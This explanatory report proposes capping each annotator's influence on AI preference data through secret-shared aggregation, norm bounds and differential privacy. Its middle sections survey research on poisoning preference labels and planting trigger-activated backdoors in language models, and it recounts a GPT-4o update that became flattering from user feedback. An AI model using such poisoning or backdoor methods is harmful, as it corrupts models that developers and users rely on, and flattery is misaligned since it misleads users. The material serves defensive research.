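# Limiting each annotator's influence on AI preference data without identifying annotators

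## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Preference data are records of which outputs of an AI model people like better. Developers collect them after a language model's initial training on text, then train the model further to produce more of what people preferred. The *annotators* who supply these judgments include paid workers and ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. Their judgments directly affect how the model behaves, so a dishonest annotator can steer it by submitting false ones. Honest judgments can also reveal things an annotator would rather keep private.

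The proposal is to limit each annotator's influence on preference data without keeping a record of who gave which answer. A developer worried about cheating would naturally keep such a record and search it for suspicious patterns, but it is also the data most likely to hurt annotators if it leaks. The proposal would instead collect preferences with the kind of system cryptographers have built for gathering statistics from phones and cars. In these systems, two servers add up numbers that neither can read, reject any number that is too large, and add random noise to the total.

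### How preference labels train a model

A *preference label* records that an annotator judged one response better than another, or gave a single response a thumbs up or down. Developers usually first use the labels to train a separate *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) describes the usual sequence. The developer samples prompts from an existing collection, generates two responses to each, asks a person to choose between them, fits the reward model to the choices, and then uses its scores to fine-tune the language model.

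To fit scores to choices, the developer needs a rule connecting them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(annotator prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that an annotator picks A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

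If the annotator picks A, which the model gave a probability of 0.82, training widens the gap between the two scores by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the annotator picks B, training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.82, about four and a half times as much. This is desirable when labels are honest, because the large updates from rare surprises balance the small updates from frequent confirmations and keep the scores calibrated. But someone who sets out to contradict the model has more influence per label than someone who agrees with it.

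Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that a response's score can be written as the scaled logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the probability of the response under the model in training divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. The prompt term cancels when the scores of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, so the Bradley-Terry formula can be applied directly to the language model's probabilities.

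Clicks from ordinary users can also enter training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery and over-agreement in check. It began withdrawing the update three days after launch. Sincere clicks probably helped make the model more flattering and agreeable, without any attacker involved.

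### Who the annotators are, and what a label gives away

Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from labeling services, paid contractors and users who opted in, according to its own account, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A later Anthropic document, reproduced by the policy-comparison site ConductAtlas, describes workers on data platforms who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors did the vetting. That averages more than 2,600 exchanges per person. Not every exchange yields a label, but a single annotator can still contribute many labels.

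Preference data can reveal private information about the people who provide it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the example of investment advisers who rate a model's recommendations. Their choices can reveal their strategies and appetite for risk. Cho and Sun describe a user who asks about changing medication and mentions being a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but the details together might well identify the user.

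These examples lead to different views of what needs protecting. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the prompt and responses as public, because they come from an existing collection, and protect only the annotator's verdict. Cho and Sun protect the whole record. Protecting the verdict is enough for a contractor judging stock prompts, who reveals only opinions, but a user rating a private conversation also reveals the conversation. The proposal protects each annotator's *contribution*, the vector (list of numbers) that summarises all of that person's labels in one round of summation. Any information from a prompt that enters the vector gets the same protection as the verdict.

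### Poisoning, length and secret shares

*Poisoning* means supplying false or strategic labels to change the trained model. How much a small group can change the model this way is an empirical question. The basic defence is to cap the size of every contribution.

Size here means *Euclidean norm*, the ordinary length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5, so a *norm bound* of 1 would exclude it. Its sender would have to shrink it to (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a fifth of the length. Under that bound, no single contribution can move the sum by more than 1. If the developer divides the sum by 10,000 annotators, each annotator can move the result by at most 1/10,000.

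A server that can read the contributions can easily enforce a cap. The proposal assumes a server that cannot read them, because it uses *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined. For example, an annotator might submit a vote of 1 using arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. Their device draws a random number, say 35, sends it to one server, and sends 63 to another. The shares add up to 98, which leaves a remainder of 1, the original vote. The share 35 alone reveals nothing about the vote, because the device was equally likely to draw 35 for a vote of 0, with 62 as the second share.

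Shares also add up. Say three annotators vote 1, 0 and 1:

| | Vote | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 35 | 63 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 80 | 17 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 12 | 86 |
| Sum modulo 97 | 2 | 30 | 69 |

Each server adds its own column and publishes the sum. The two sums, 30 and 69, add up to 99, which leaves remainder 2, the correct count. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) start from this scheme in *Prio*, requiring the modulus to be larger than the largest possible total, and then point out its flaw. If the third annotator cheats and submits 50, as shares 12 and 38, the published total becomes 51, and neither server can notice because 38 looks as random as 86. Talwar (2022), in *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data*, identifies the same flaw in many protocols for summing vectors, where a malicious participant can send a vector of arbitrary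 length undetected. So naively hiding the contributions removes the cap meant to limit a poisoner.

### Differential privacy for a whole annotator

Secret sharing hides individual votes but not their total, so anyone who knows the total and every vote but one can find the remaining vote by subtraction. *Differential privacy* addresses this by adding random noise, and it provides an exact privacy guarantee.

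Let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with all of one annotator's labels removed. Let M be the whole procedure that turns data into a published result, noise included. M gives *annotator-level differential privacy* if, for every such pair taken in either order, and every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

*Epsilon* (ε) limits how much one person's presence can multiply the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an outcome that had a 10% chance without you has at most about an 11% chance with you. At ε = 1 the maximum is about 27%. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the inequality alone guarantees very little. A smaller epsilon means more privacy and usually more noise. *Delta* (δ) is roughly the probability that the epsilon guarantee fails. It has to be tiny, because with 10,000 annotators and δ = 1/10,000, a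 system that published all the labels of one randomly chosen annotator would satisfy the inequality.

Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which one person's data changes instead of disappearing. Changing the data amounts to removing it and then adding the new version, so the kind of guarantee described above also covers changes, but with up to twice the epsilon and a larger delta.

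It matters whether a privacy guarantee covers a single label or all of an annotator's labels. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) defines its guarantee for datasets that differ in one flipped preference, which gives little protection to an annotator who has supplied hundreds. Another method, randomized response, randomly flips some labels before anyone sees them. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the probability of keeping the true label as exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. Protecting an annotator with 100 labels at the same overall ε leaves each label only a hundredth of it, which lowers the probability to 50.25%. Zhang and colleagues show that the method's estimation error then grows with the square root of the number of labels per person, so collecting more labels from each annotator makes the estimate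 worse.

Randomized response is attractive because annotators need not trust any server. But adding noise once, to the total, usually takes much less noise for the same epsilon. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh illustrate how noise on every device reduces accuracy with a vendor counting an app that 1% of a million phones have installed. If each phone flips its answer with probability 0.49, the vendor wrongly concludes about a third of the time that no phone has the app. Adding noise only to the total ordinarily requires someone to see the raw data, but secret sharing lets the servers compute the total and add noise to it without anyone seeing that data.

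### The four steps

The closest existing template is *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, a draft internet standard by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (October 2026), designed for measurements such as how long an operation takes. Talwar's protocol is closer in content, though, since it sums the high-dimensional vectors produced when devices jointly train a model. For preference labels, the proposal works as follows.

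1. The annotator's device turns the labels into a contribution and splits it into two shares, one for each of two servers, the *aggregators*. It encrypts each share so that only the intended aggregator can open it.
2. The aggregators jointly check that the hidden contribution is within the norm bound and discard it if not. They cannot rely on the device for this, because a cheat can run any software they like. In most designs the device attaches a *validity proof*, which shows that the contribution obeys the public rule and reveals nothing else about it.
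3. Each aggregator adds up its shares of the accepted contributions.
4. Each aggregator adds random noise to its own sum and releases the result to the developer, who combines the two noisy sums and uses the total to train the model.

The norm bound limits what a poisoner can do. The aggregators also use it to decide how much noise to add, since the noise has to mask the largest difference one annotator could make. Without a bound, no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

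Noise is optional in these systems. Prio adds none by itself, and Geoghegan and colleagues leave the choice to each deployment's operators. But they require the operators to set a minimum batch size, because a sum over very few people reveals too much about each of them.

### Who has to be honest

The four steps protect annotators' privacy as long as at least one aggregator follows the rules. If both break them, they can combine their shares, 35 and 63, to recover the 1. If each aggregator adds enough noise to suffice alone, the same protection extends to the published total.

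Unlike privacy, a correct total requires both aggregators to be honest. In the example above, server 2 could publish 79 instead of 69, and the count would come out as 12 with no sign that anything was wrong. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this weakness because, they argue, defending against dishonest servers would weaken privacy and slow the system, and a handful of servers with known administrators is easier to police than millions of clients. Talwar's privacy guarantee likewise assumes one honest server, while the size check assumes that all of them are honest.

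Geoghegan and colleagues allow the party that receives the total to act as one of the aggregators, so an AI developer could run one itself and recruit an outside organisation to run the other. Annotators who distrust the developer would then depend on that organisation alone for their privacy, and the developer would depend on it for an accurate total. Geoghegan and colleagues also warn that if both aggregators keep unencrypted shares with the same cloud provider, that provider can reconstruct the contributions.

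### Bounding, detecting, attributing

People who hear that such a system "stops poisoning" may have any of three aims in mind.

*Bounding influence* means limiting how far one annotator can move the total, whatever they submit and whatever their motive. Talwar's definition of robustness sets such a limit by requiring that including any one participant change the sum by at most a fixed length, except with small probability. The limit applies per participant, so one person with fifty accounts could move the sum by up to fifty times that length.

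*Detecting poisoning* means telling a false contribution from a sincere one. An annotator who thinks response A is better but clicks B submits a *valid but false contribution*, which has the right format and an acceptable length. Geoghegan and colleagues say explicitly that their protocol does not address this. A user who spent 30 seconds on a task can report 60, because the protocol's size check excludes only absurd values, such as a million seconds or minus twenty. Cryptographers also use the word "detect" for this size check, which can confuse newcomers. When Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* that servers can detect invalid measurements, they mean measurements outside the permitted range.

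*Attribution* means linking a suspect contribution to the person or account that made it. This requires some record of who sent what, which creates a risk of theft and brings legal duties. A weaker kind of record shows only who sent something. Geoghegan and colleagues let deployments authenticate participants, so an aggregator might know that a certain account uploaded a contribution without knowing its content. That would be enough to suspend an account whose contributions keep failing the size check, but not to identify one that submits dishonest contributions within the limits. A developer might also have good evidence of poisoning, because its reward model has begun to prefer bad answers on a trusted test set, without knowing who among 50,000 people was responsible.

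## How much can one annotator, or a small group, change a model?

About a hundred false votes can noticeably change how a small language model answers multiple-choice questions, even when they are mixed with ten thousand ordinary votes. Getting the model to repeat the falsehood in its own words usually takes far more false votes. Many experiments give the attacker powers that annotators often lack, such as writing the responses or choosing which labels to falsify across the whole dataset, so the percentages they report are hard to compare.

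### An attacker who only writes prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack by an ordinary user, who can write prompts and give thumbs up or down but cannot write the model's responses. Because those responses vary randomly, the user can write prompts that sometimes draw out a falsehood, and give it a thumbs up when it appears.

The MIT researchers built training sets to resemble the logs of a live service, rather than collecting votes from one. They mixed poisoned items with ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mostly with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that learns from a thumbs up or down on a single response instead of from pairs of responses. To check that the attack was feasible, they measured how often models gave the false answer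 to such prompts. GPT-5 did so 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr 68%.

One falsehood was that an invented animal exists. Training on a set of 2,000 items, 200 of them poisoned, raised the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model picked the false statement over the true one from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how the attacker wrote the prompts. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version of the attack only removed the model's preference for the true statement, while the stronger one created a modest preference for the false one. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely moved, so a routine check of the model's abilities would have missed the change.

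The researchers used false financial news to test whether ordinary data would dilute the effect of poisoned data. Without any poisoned items, the model picked the false headlines 34% of the time. Adding 100 poisoned items raised that rate by a statistically significant amount, and it was still 73% after the researchers added 10,000 ordinary items.

Most of the effect disappeared when Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions. With training sets of up to 5,000 items and up to 40% poison, the model gave its usual answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was the exception. Poisoning 200 items out of 2,000 led the model to switch off a standard security check in 60% of its programs. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing tendency than to teach it a claim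 that contradicts what it has learned.

The attack was also weaker under DPO. The animal data that produced rates of 51% to 65% under KTO produced 11% on multiple-choice questions (reported relative to the model before training) and 5% on open-ended ones. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but the numbers look much smaller.

### Why honest data may fail to dilute the poison

Each training item pushes the model's parameters in a direction computed from the item's *gradient*. Hillel and colleagues hypothesise that poisoned items all push in the same direction, and that ordinary items do not cancel this push because they push largely at right angles to it.

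Rough arithmetic shows why this could work. If every push has length 1, 100 poisoned items add up to a push of 100 in the attacker's direction. In a model with a million adjustable parameters, a push of the same length in a random direction typically moves the model only about 1/1,000 of a unit along the attacker's direction, forwards or backwards. Ten thousand of these random pushes mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around 0.1, which is about a thousandth of the push from the poisoned items.

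The hypothesis is plausible but untested, because the experiments measured the model's answers, not the directions in which votes pushed the model. It also shouldn't hold for every target. Many honest users rate answers for politeness, so their votes would push directly against someone trying to make the model rude, whereas few rate answers about an invented animal.

An annotator's influence also depends on the training procedure. In these experiments, adding ordinary items lengthened the training run without reducing how much each poisoned item changed the model. If a server instead averages contributions over all annotators, each contribution changes the model less as more people join, but a developer who compensates with more or larger training steps would undo some of that protection.

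### Attackers who choose the labels or write the text

Earlier experiments mostly gave the attacker more power. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) let the attacker search a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons and flip 5% of the safety labels to make answers longer, which matters because providers commonly charge by length. The poisoned model, a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one on 73% of prompts. When the researchers instead flipped randomly chosen labels that had favoured the shorter response, the figure was 57%, so choosing the labels carefully made a large difference.

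In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker write responses as well. They made 1–5% of the data comparisons designed to favour responses that praised, or in other runs criticised, a chosen subject such as Coca-Cola or refugees. The reward model trained on this data scored such responses above the ones people had originally preferred in 80–95% of cases. Poisoning explains only part of this result on the dataset drawn from Reddit, where the average was 90% but an unpoisoned reward model already favoured the inserted responses 65% of the time. On the other dataset, poisoning raised the average from 22% to 88%.

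In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could only flip labels, but again anywhere in the dataset. The attacker tried to make one particular response outrank others. Flipping 0.3% of the labels in a safety dataset of 30,000 items, or about 90 labels, gave a 100% success rate in a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. The researchers attribute this to the same responses recurring in many comparisons, which lets an attacker concentrate on the ones that matter. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. The method did much worse in two of three simulated robot-control tasks, where flipping 10% of the labels achieved only slightly more than 50% success. An annotator who labels 90 comparisons could not easily copy the attack, because annotators do not usually choose which comparisons they receive.

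In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied how few labels a well-informed attacker would need to flip to change a reward model. They treated the reward model as a fixed list of numerical features for each response, with one trainable weight per feature. If a dataset has far more labels than the model has features, many different sets of flips lead to the same weights, and the attacker can use standard optimisation software to look for the smallest set. The researchers proved upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of flips.

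In tests that started from the *RLHFPoison* attack, their method reduced the number of label flips by 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20–30% on one of about 161,000. It gave no reduction on a dataset with fewer training comparisons than features. Some of the reductions also weakened the attack. For the smallest model, cutting the flips by 30% halved the increase in answer length. Even after that cut, the attacker would have to flip more than 5,000 labels.

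### A poisoned preference may not reach the output

Corrupting a reward model is often much easier than corrupting the language model trained on its scores. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who writes prompts containing a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful response as better. The annotator's aim is to create a *backdoor*, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present.

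When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 212 conversations, or 0.5% of an Anthropic dataset, a reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the backdoor trigger fell from 73% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. The backdoor did not appear in the language model until they poisoned about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 conversations. A backdoor restricted to one topic required poisoning 3%. They suspect that the training is robust to malicious labels for the same reason it is robust to ordinary disagreement among annotators.

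A similar gap appears under DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues trained two models on comparisons of which 10% were poisoned. In each poisoned comparison, the winning response took a negative stance toward AI and the losing one gave similar information without that stance. On new prompts about AI, Pythia-2.8B expressed the negative stance in 30% of its responses and Qwen2.5-7B in 7%, up from 1% for both.

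Yet both models had learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly, giving the attacker's response the higher probability in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that a model can learn this preference without often writing the attacker's response, because DPO trains it to favour the winner relative to the loser, and both can remain unlikely compared with everything else the model might write. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses, was far more vulnerable in the same study, with success rates of 82–100% when 2–10% of the data was poisoned, though those tests used other tasks and models. The researchers ran each configuration once, so the gap between 30% and 7% is weak evidence that one model resists poisoning better than the other.

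The results of *LLM Hypnosis* fit this pattern, because a multiple-choice question tests how a model ranks two statements and an open-ended question tests what it writes. The label-flipping attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues fits less well. With 1% of the labels flipped, the language model trained on the poisoned reward model chose the target response 93% of the time, up from under 1%. But making a model give one particular response is a much narrower goal than making it misbehave on any prompt that contains a trigger.

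### Does the number of poisoned items matter, or their share?

A developer can protect a model by collecting more honest data if the harm from false labels depends on their share of the dataset. If it depends on their number instead, a hundred false labels are as dangerous among ten million labels as among ten thousand.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as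 the smallest. The number also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In both experiments, though, the attacker wrote text for the model to imitate, and the researchers did not test preference labels.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of training data that is poisoned matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts, counting repeats. Training twice on data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%, even though it exposed the model to more poisoned prompts. This is weak evidence, because repeating an example probably teaches a model less than adding a new one.

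Theory also offers some support for looking at the share of the data an attacker controls. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analysed an attacker who adds invented comparisons to an existing dataset to make a model adopt a chosen behaviour. According to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts these large additions with the small, well-chosen sets of label flips that Yang and colleagues looked for.

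Yang and colleagues studied a simplified version of DPO in which a weighted sum of features determines how likely each response is. They proved that flipping a label changes its push on the model by the same amount at every stage of training. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the two possible labels pushed the score gap in opposite directions, so flipping the label changes the push by 0.18 + 0.82 = 1. The two numbers add up to 1 for any probability.

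This leads to a minimum number of flips. Imagine a model that already behaves as the attacker wants, and let g be the total push that training on the honest data would exert on it. The flips have to cancel g, or training will move the model away. Each flip can contribute a push of length at most 2β, where β is a scaling factor in DPO and the features of each response form a vector no longer than 1. Therefore

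number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips, and possibly many more, because the available flips may not point in the right direction.

The formula may reconcile the conflicting findings, although Yang and colleagues did not test this. The push g is mostly a sum over honest comparisons. If these are relevant to the attacker's target, doubling the honest data roughly doubles g and therefore the minimum number of flips, so the attack depends on the share of labels flipped. If they are unrelated to the target, as with a secret trigger phrase, more honest data barely changes g, and the attack depends on the number of flips instead. An attacker with few labels should therefore do best on subjects that honest comparisons rarely cover.

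### Have real annotators done this?

Researchers created or altered the data themselves in every attack described above. The experiments show what training on poisoned data can do to a model, but not how often annotators supply such data.

Wu, Wang and colleagues list several ways a saboteur could get into the annotation process, such as joining a crowdsourcing platform like Amazon Mechanical Turk, getting a job through an outsourcing firm, bribing existing annotators, creating fake accounts or infecting users' devices with malware. All of these are plausible, but they are possibilities rather than reported incidents. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, and add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of planting text on the public web.

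The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is better evidence that feedback can push a deployed model in a direction its developer did not intend, but it is not evidence of sabotage. Overall, there is fairly strong evidence that models are vulnerable but weak evidence that annotators are exploiting that vulnerability. A lack of reported cases would not be very reassuring, because a dishonest preference can look just like an honest but unusual one.

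### Which attacks would a cap per annotator limit?

A cap on each annotator's contribution directly limits an attack only if the attack depends on one person contributing a lot. The table sorts the experiments by the main cause of the change in the model.

| Study | Attacker's powers | Poison | Effect | What does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Writes prompts, votes | 100 items with 10,000 ordinary ones | Picks false headline 73% of the time (34% without poison) | One person's many labels |
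| Rando and Tramèr | Writes prompts, labels responses | About 5% of conversations | Backdoor in the language model | One prolific person's labels, or a small group's |
| Wang and colleagues | Flips labels anywhere in the dataset | 5% of labels | Longer answers on 73% of prompts | Many people |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Flips labels anywhere in the dataset | 0.3% of labels | Reward model favours target response, 100% success | Many people |
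| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Writes responses and labels | 1–5% of comparisons | Reward model favours inserted responses in 80–95% of cases | Response text |
| Wu, Hong and colleagues | Writes responses and labels | 10% of comparisons | Negative stance in 30% and 7% of responses (1% before) | Response text |
| Souly and colleagues | Writes training documents | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Response text |

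One person could easily cast a hundred false votes, given how many exchanges Anthropic's contractors average in a year. If the orthogonality hypothesis is right, a cap would reduce that person's influence more than an honest annotator's. The attacker's hundred pushes of length 1, all in the same direction, add up to a vector of length 100, while an honest annotator's hundred pushes, at right angles to one another, add up to a vector of length √100 = 10. A cap of 10 would leave the honest annotator's contribution unchanged and cut the attacker's to a tenth, though the attacker could still come back in later rounds.

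A cap does much less against an attack that requires flipping particular labels scattered across the dataset. Colluding annotators could each flip a few while staying within the cap. One person with enough fake accounts could do the same.

Someone who controls the response text need not be an annotator. A company that sells a developer ready-made comparisons supplies both the text and the labels, so a limit on each annotator doesn't apply to it. Controlling the text can also make each poisoned item far more effective. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, 200 poisoned items out of 2,000 made the model repeat the falsehood in 93% of its open-ended answers. The same number of items from a user who could only prompt and vote had not changed its open-ended answers about the invented animal. A developer who lets annotators write or edit responses gives them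 some of this extra power, even if every contribution stays under the cap.

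## How can preference labels be turned into vectors that can be summed?

The aggregators can only add lists of numbers, so an annotator's device has to turn "I preferred response A" into numbers whose total is useful for training. It could send vote counts, a gradient for a simple reward model, or an update to a neural network. Vote counts give the developer a reusable dataset, but they only work when many people judge the same comparisons. Gradients and updates also work for private conversations, but each total is useful for only one training step.

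### Counting votes on a fixed list

The developer can publish a list of comparisons and give each one two slots, one per response. The annotator's device puts a 1 in the slot of each preferred response and a 0 everywhere else. On a list of three comparisons, someone who picks A in the first, skips the second and picks B in the third sends the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Adding up the vectors gives the number of annotators who chose each response.

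A developer can fit the Bradley-Terry model using only these totals. If 20 people choose A and 13 choose B, the probability of those votes is p²⁰(1 − p)¹³, where p is the probability that a person chooses A, regardless of who cast which vote. The developer can train any number of reward models on the totals and reread the comparisons that led to a strange result, losing only the patterns across one person's votes.

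An annotator who casts m votes sends a vector with Euclidean norm √m, so a norm bound of 10 allows 100 votes. It also allows a dishonest annotator to vote ten times for the same response by putting a 10 in one slot. This encoding therefore needs a stricter rule that every entry must be 0 or 1, which systems like Prio can also check.

The list of comparisons has to be short enough for each one to collect many votes. If 10,000 annotators each cast 100 votes on 30,000 comparisons, each comparison gets about 33 votes on average. Users rating their own conversations almost never judge the same pair of responses, so most totals would be one person's vote.

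### The gradient of a linear reward model

A linear reward model describes each response by a fixed list of features and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Each annotator's device can compute these features for a private conversation, so annotators don't need to judge the same comparisons.

Let w be the current weights, and let x be the features of response A minus those of response B. Let y be 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 if they prefer B. The gap between the two scores is w·x, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)) as the probability of A. The annotator's contribution, before any scaling, is

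g = Σ (y − p) x

with the sum running over all of that annotator's labels. This is the gradient of the log-probability of the labels, the direction in which changing the weights makes them more probable fastest. The developer adds a small multiple of everyone's summed contributions to w, then repeats the process with the new weights.

Say the two features are length and politeness, and the current weights are (1, 0.5), so the model mostly rewards length. One annotator supplies three labels:

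| Comparison | x (length, politeness) | w·x | p | Choice | y − p | (y − p) x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 | A | 0.18 | (0.18, 0.18) |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 | (−0.50, 1.00) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.88 | B | −0.88 | (−1.76, 0) |
| Sum | | | | | | (−2.08, 1.18) |

This annotator's labels lower the weight on length and raise the weight on politeness. The third label has the most influence because the model gave it the lowest probability.

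The sum has length √(2.08² + 1.18²) ≈ 2.39. If the norm bound is 1, the device divides the sum by 2.39 and gets (−0.87, 0.49). It would not change a vector shorter than 1.

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so the device also has to round. *PINE* (2023), a protocol for checking the length of secret-shared vectors, keeps 15 bits of precision per entry, which means multiplying everything by 2¹⁵ = 32,768 before rounding. The example vector becomes (−28,508, 16,056) and the norm bound 32,768.

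### Three labels or three thousand

If a contractor supplies 3,000 labels, a thousand of each kind in the table, their sum is (−2,080, 1,180), with a length of about 2,390. Scaling reduces it to the same (−0.87, 0.49). The contractor therefore has as much influence as the person with three labels, and each of the contractor's labels has a thousandth of the influence of one of that person's labels.

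Scaling gives a direction estimated from three labels the same weight as one estimated from 3,000. A developer wants this if the contractor who supplied the 3,000 labels is dishonest, but it wastes good evidence if they are honest. Random errors in individual labels average out, so a direction estimated from 3,000 independent labels is about √1,000 ≈ 32 times more precise than one estimated from three.

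Raising the bound to 2,400 would let the contractor's whole contribution through, but it would also let someone with three labels multiply theirs by a thousand. The aggregators can check the vector's length but not how many labels went into it. Everyone, including someone who has just opened an account, can therefore have as much influence as the aggregators allow the most prolific annotator.

Scaling also changes what the developer is optimising, from an average over labels to something closer to an average over people. Without scaling, the contributions sum to exactly the gradient the developer would have computed from the pooled labels. Giving people more equal weight may be fairer if annotators differ in taste, but it is worse if the prolific ones are better at the job.

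### Updating a neural network

For a neural reward model, the device downloads the current model, trains it for a few steps on the annotator's labels, and subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. It scales this difference to the norm bound and sends it.

The same approach works with DPO. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) writes the gradient for one comparison as a number multiplied by the difference between two vectors, as in the linear case. Here, each vector shows how changing the model's parameters would affect the log-probability of one response, so both vectors change during training, unlike the fixed features in the linear case.

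These contributions can be very large. Jiang's experiments use DistilGPT-2, a small language model with about 82 million parameters. At 8 bytes per entry, roughly what *PINE* uses, one uncompressed share of a full update would take about 650 megabytes each round.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the vector much shorter. It leaves a large matrix of parameters frozen and trains an *adapter*, two thin matrices whose product is added to the large one. In an example from *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), a 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while its adapter has 12,288. A share of that adapter's update would take about 98 kilobytes.

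However, averaging the adapters' two thin matrices separately doesn't always average the changes they produce. If each matrix were a single number, one annotator's device might arrive at 1 and 1 and another's at −1 and −1. Both products are 1, so the annotators want the same change, but the averages are 0 and 0, whose product is 0. Freezing one matrix and training only the other avoids this problem.

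### What federated preference learning has tried

Researchers already use *federated learning* to train models on preferences that stay on separate machines. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the results. Whether this resembles the proposal depends partly on whether each client is a single person.

The closest match is *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later published at ICLR. Its method, FedBis, trains a *binary selector*, a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs "A" or "B". The server then generates its own pairs of responses, labels them with the selector, and trains the final model on those labels with DPO. A variant, FedBiscuit, trains three or five selectors on clusters of clients with similar preferences and labels each pair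 by majority vote.

In the Reddit post summarisation task, the clients were 53 real annotators who had supplied 92,858 comparisons. The number per annotator ranged from one to 12,985, so the busiest annotator supplied 14% of the labels. If every contribution were capped at the same length and all 53 reached the cap, that person's share would fall below 2%.

Training ran for 500 rounds with five clients in each. A judge model rated Gemma-2B's summaries above human-written ones 67% of the time before FedBis and 77–87% after, depending on which model served as the selector. When clients instead trained Gemma directly with DPO, the figure was 49%. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO works poorly when the responses in the clients' data don't resemble the model's own.

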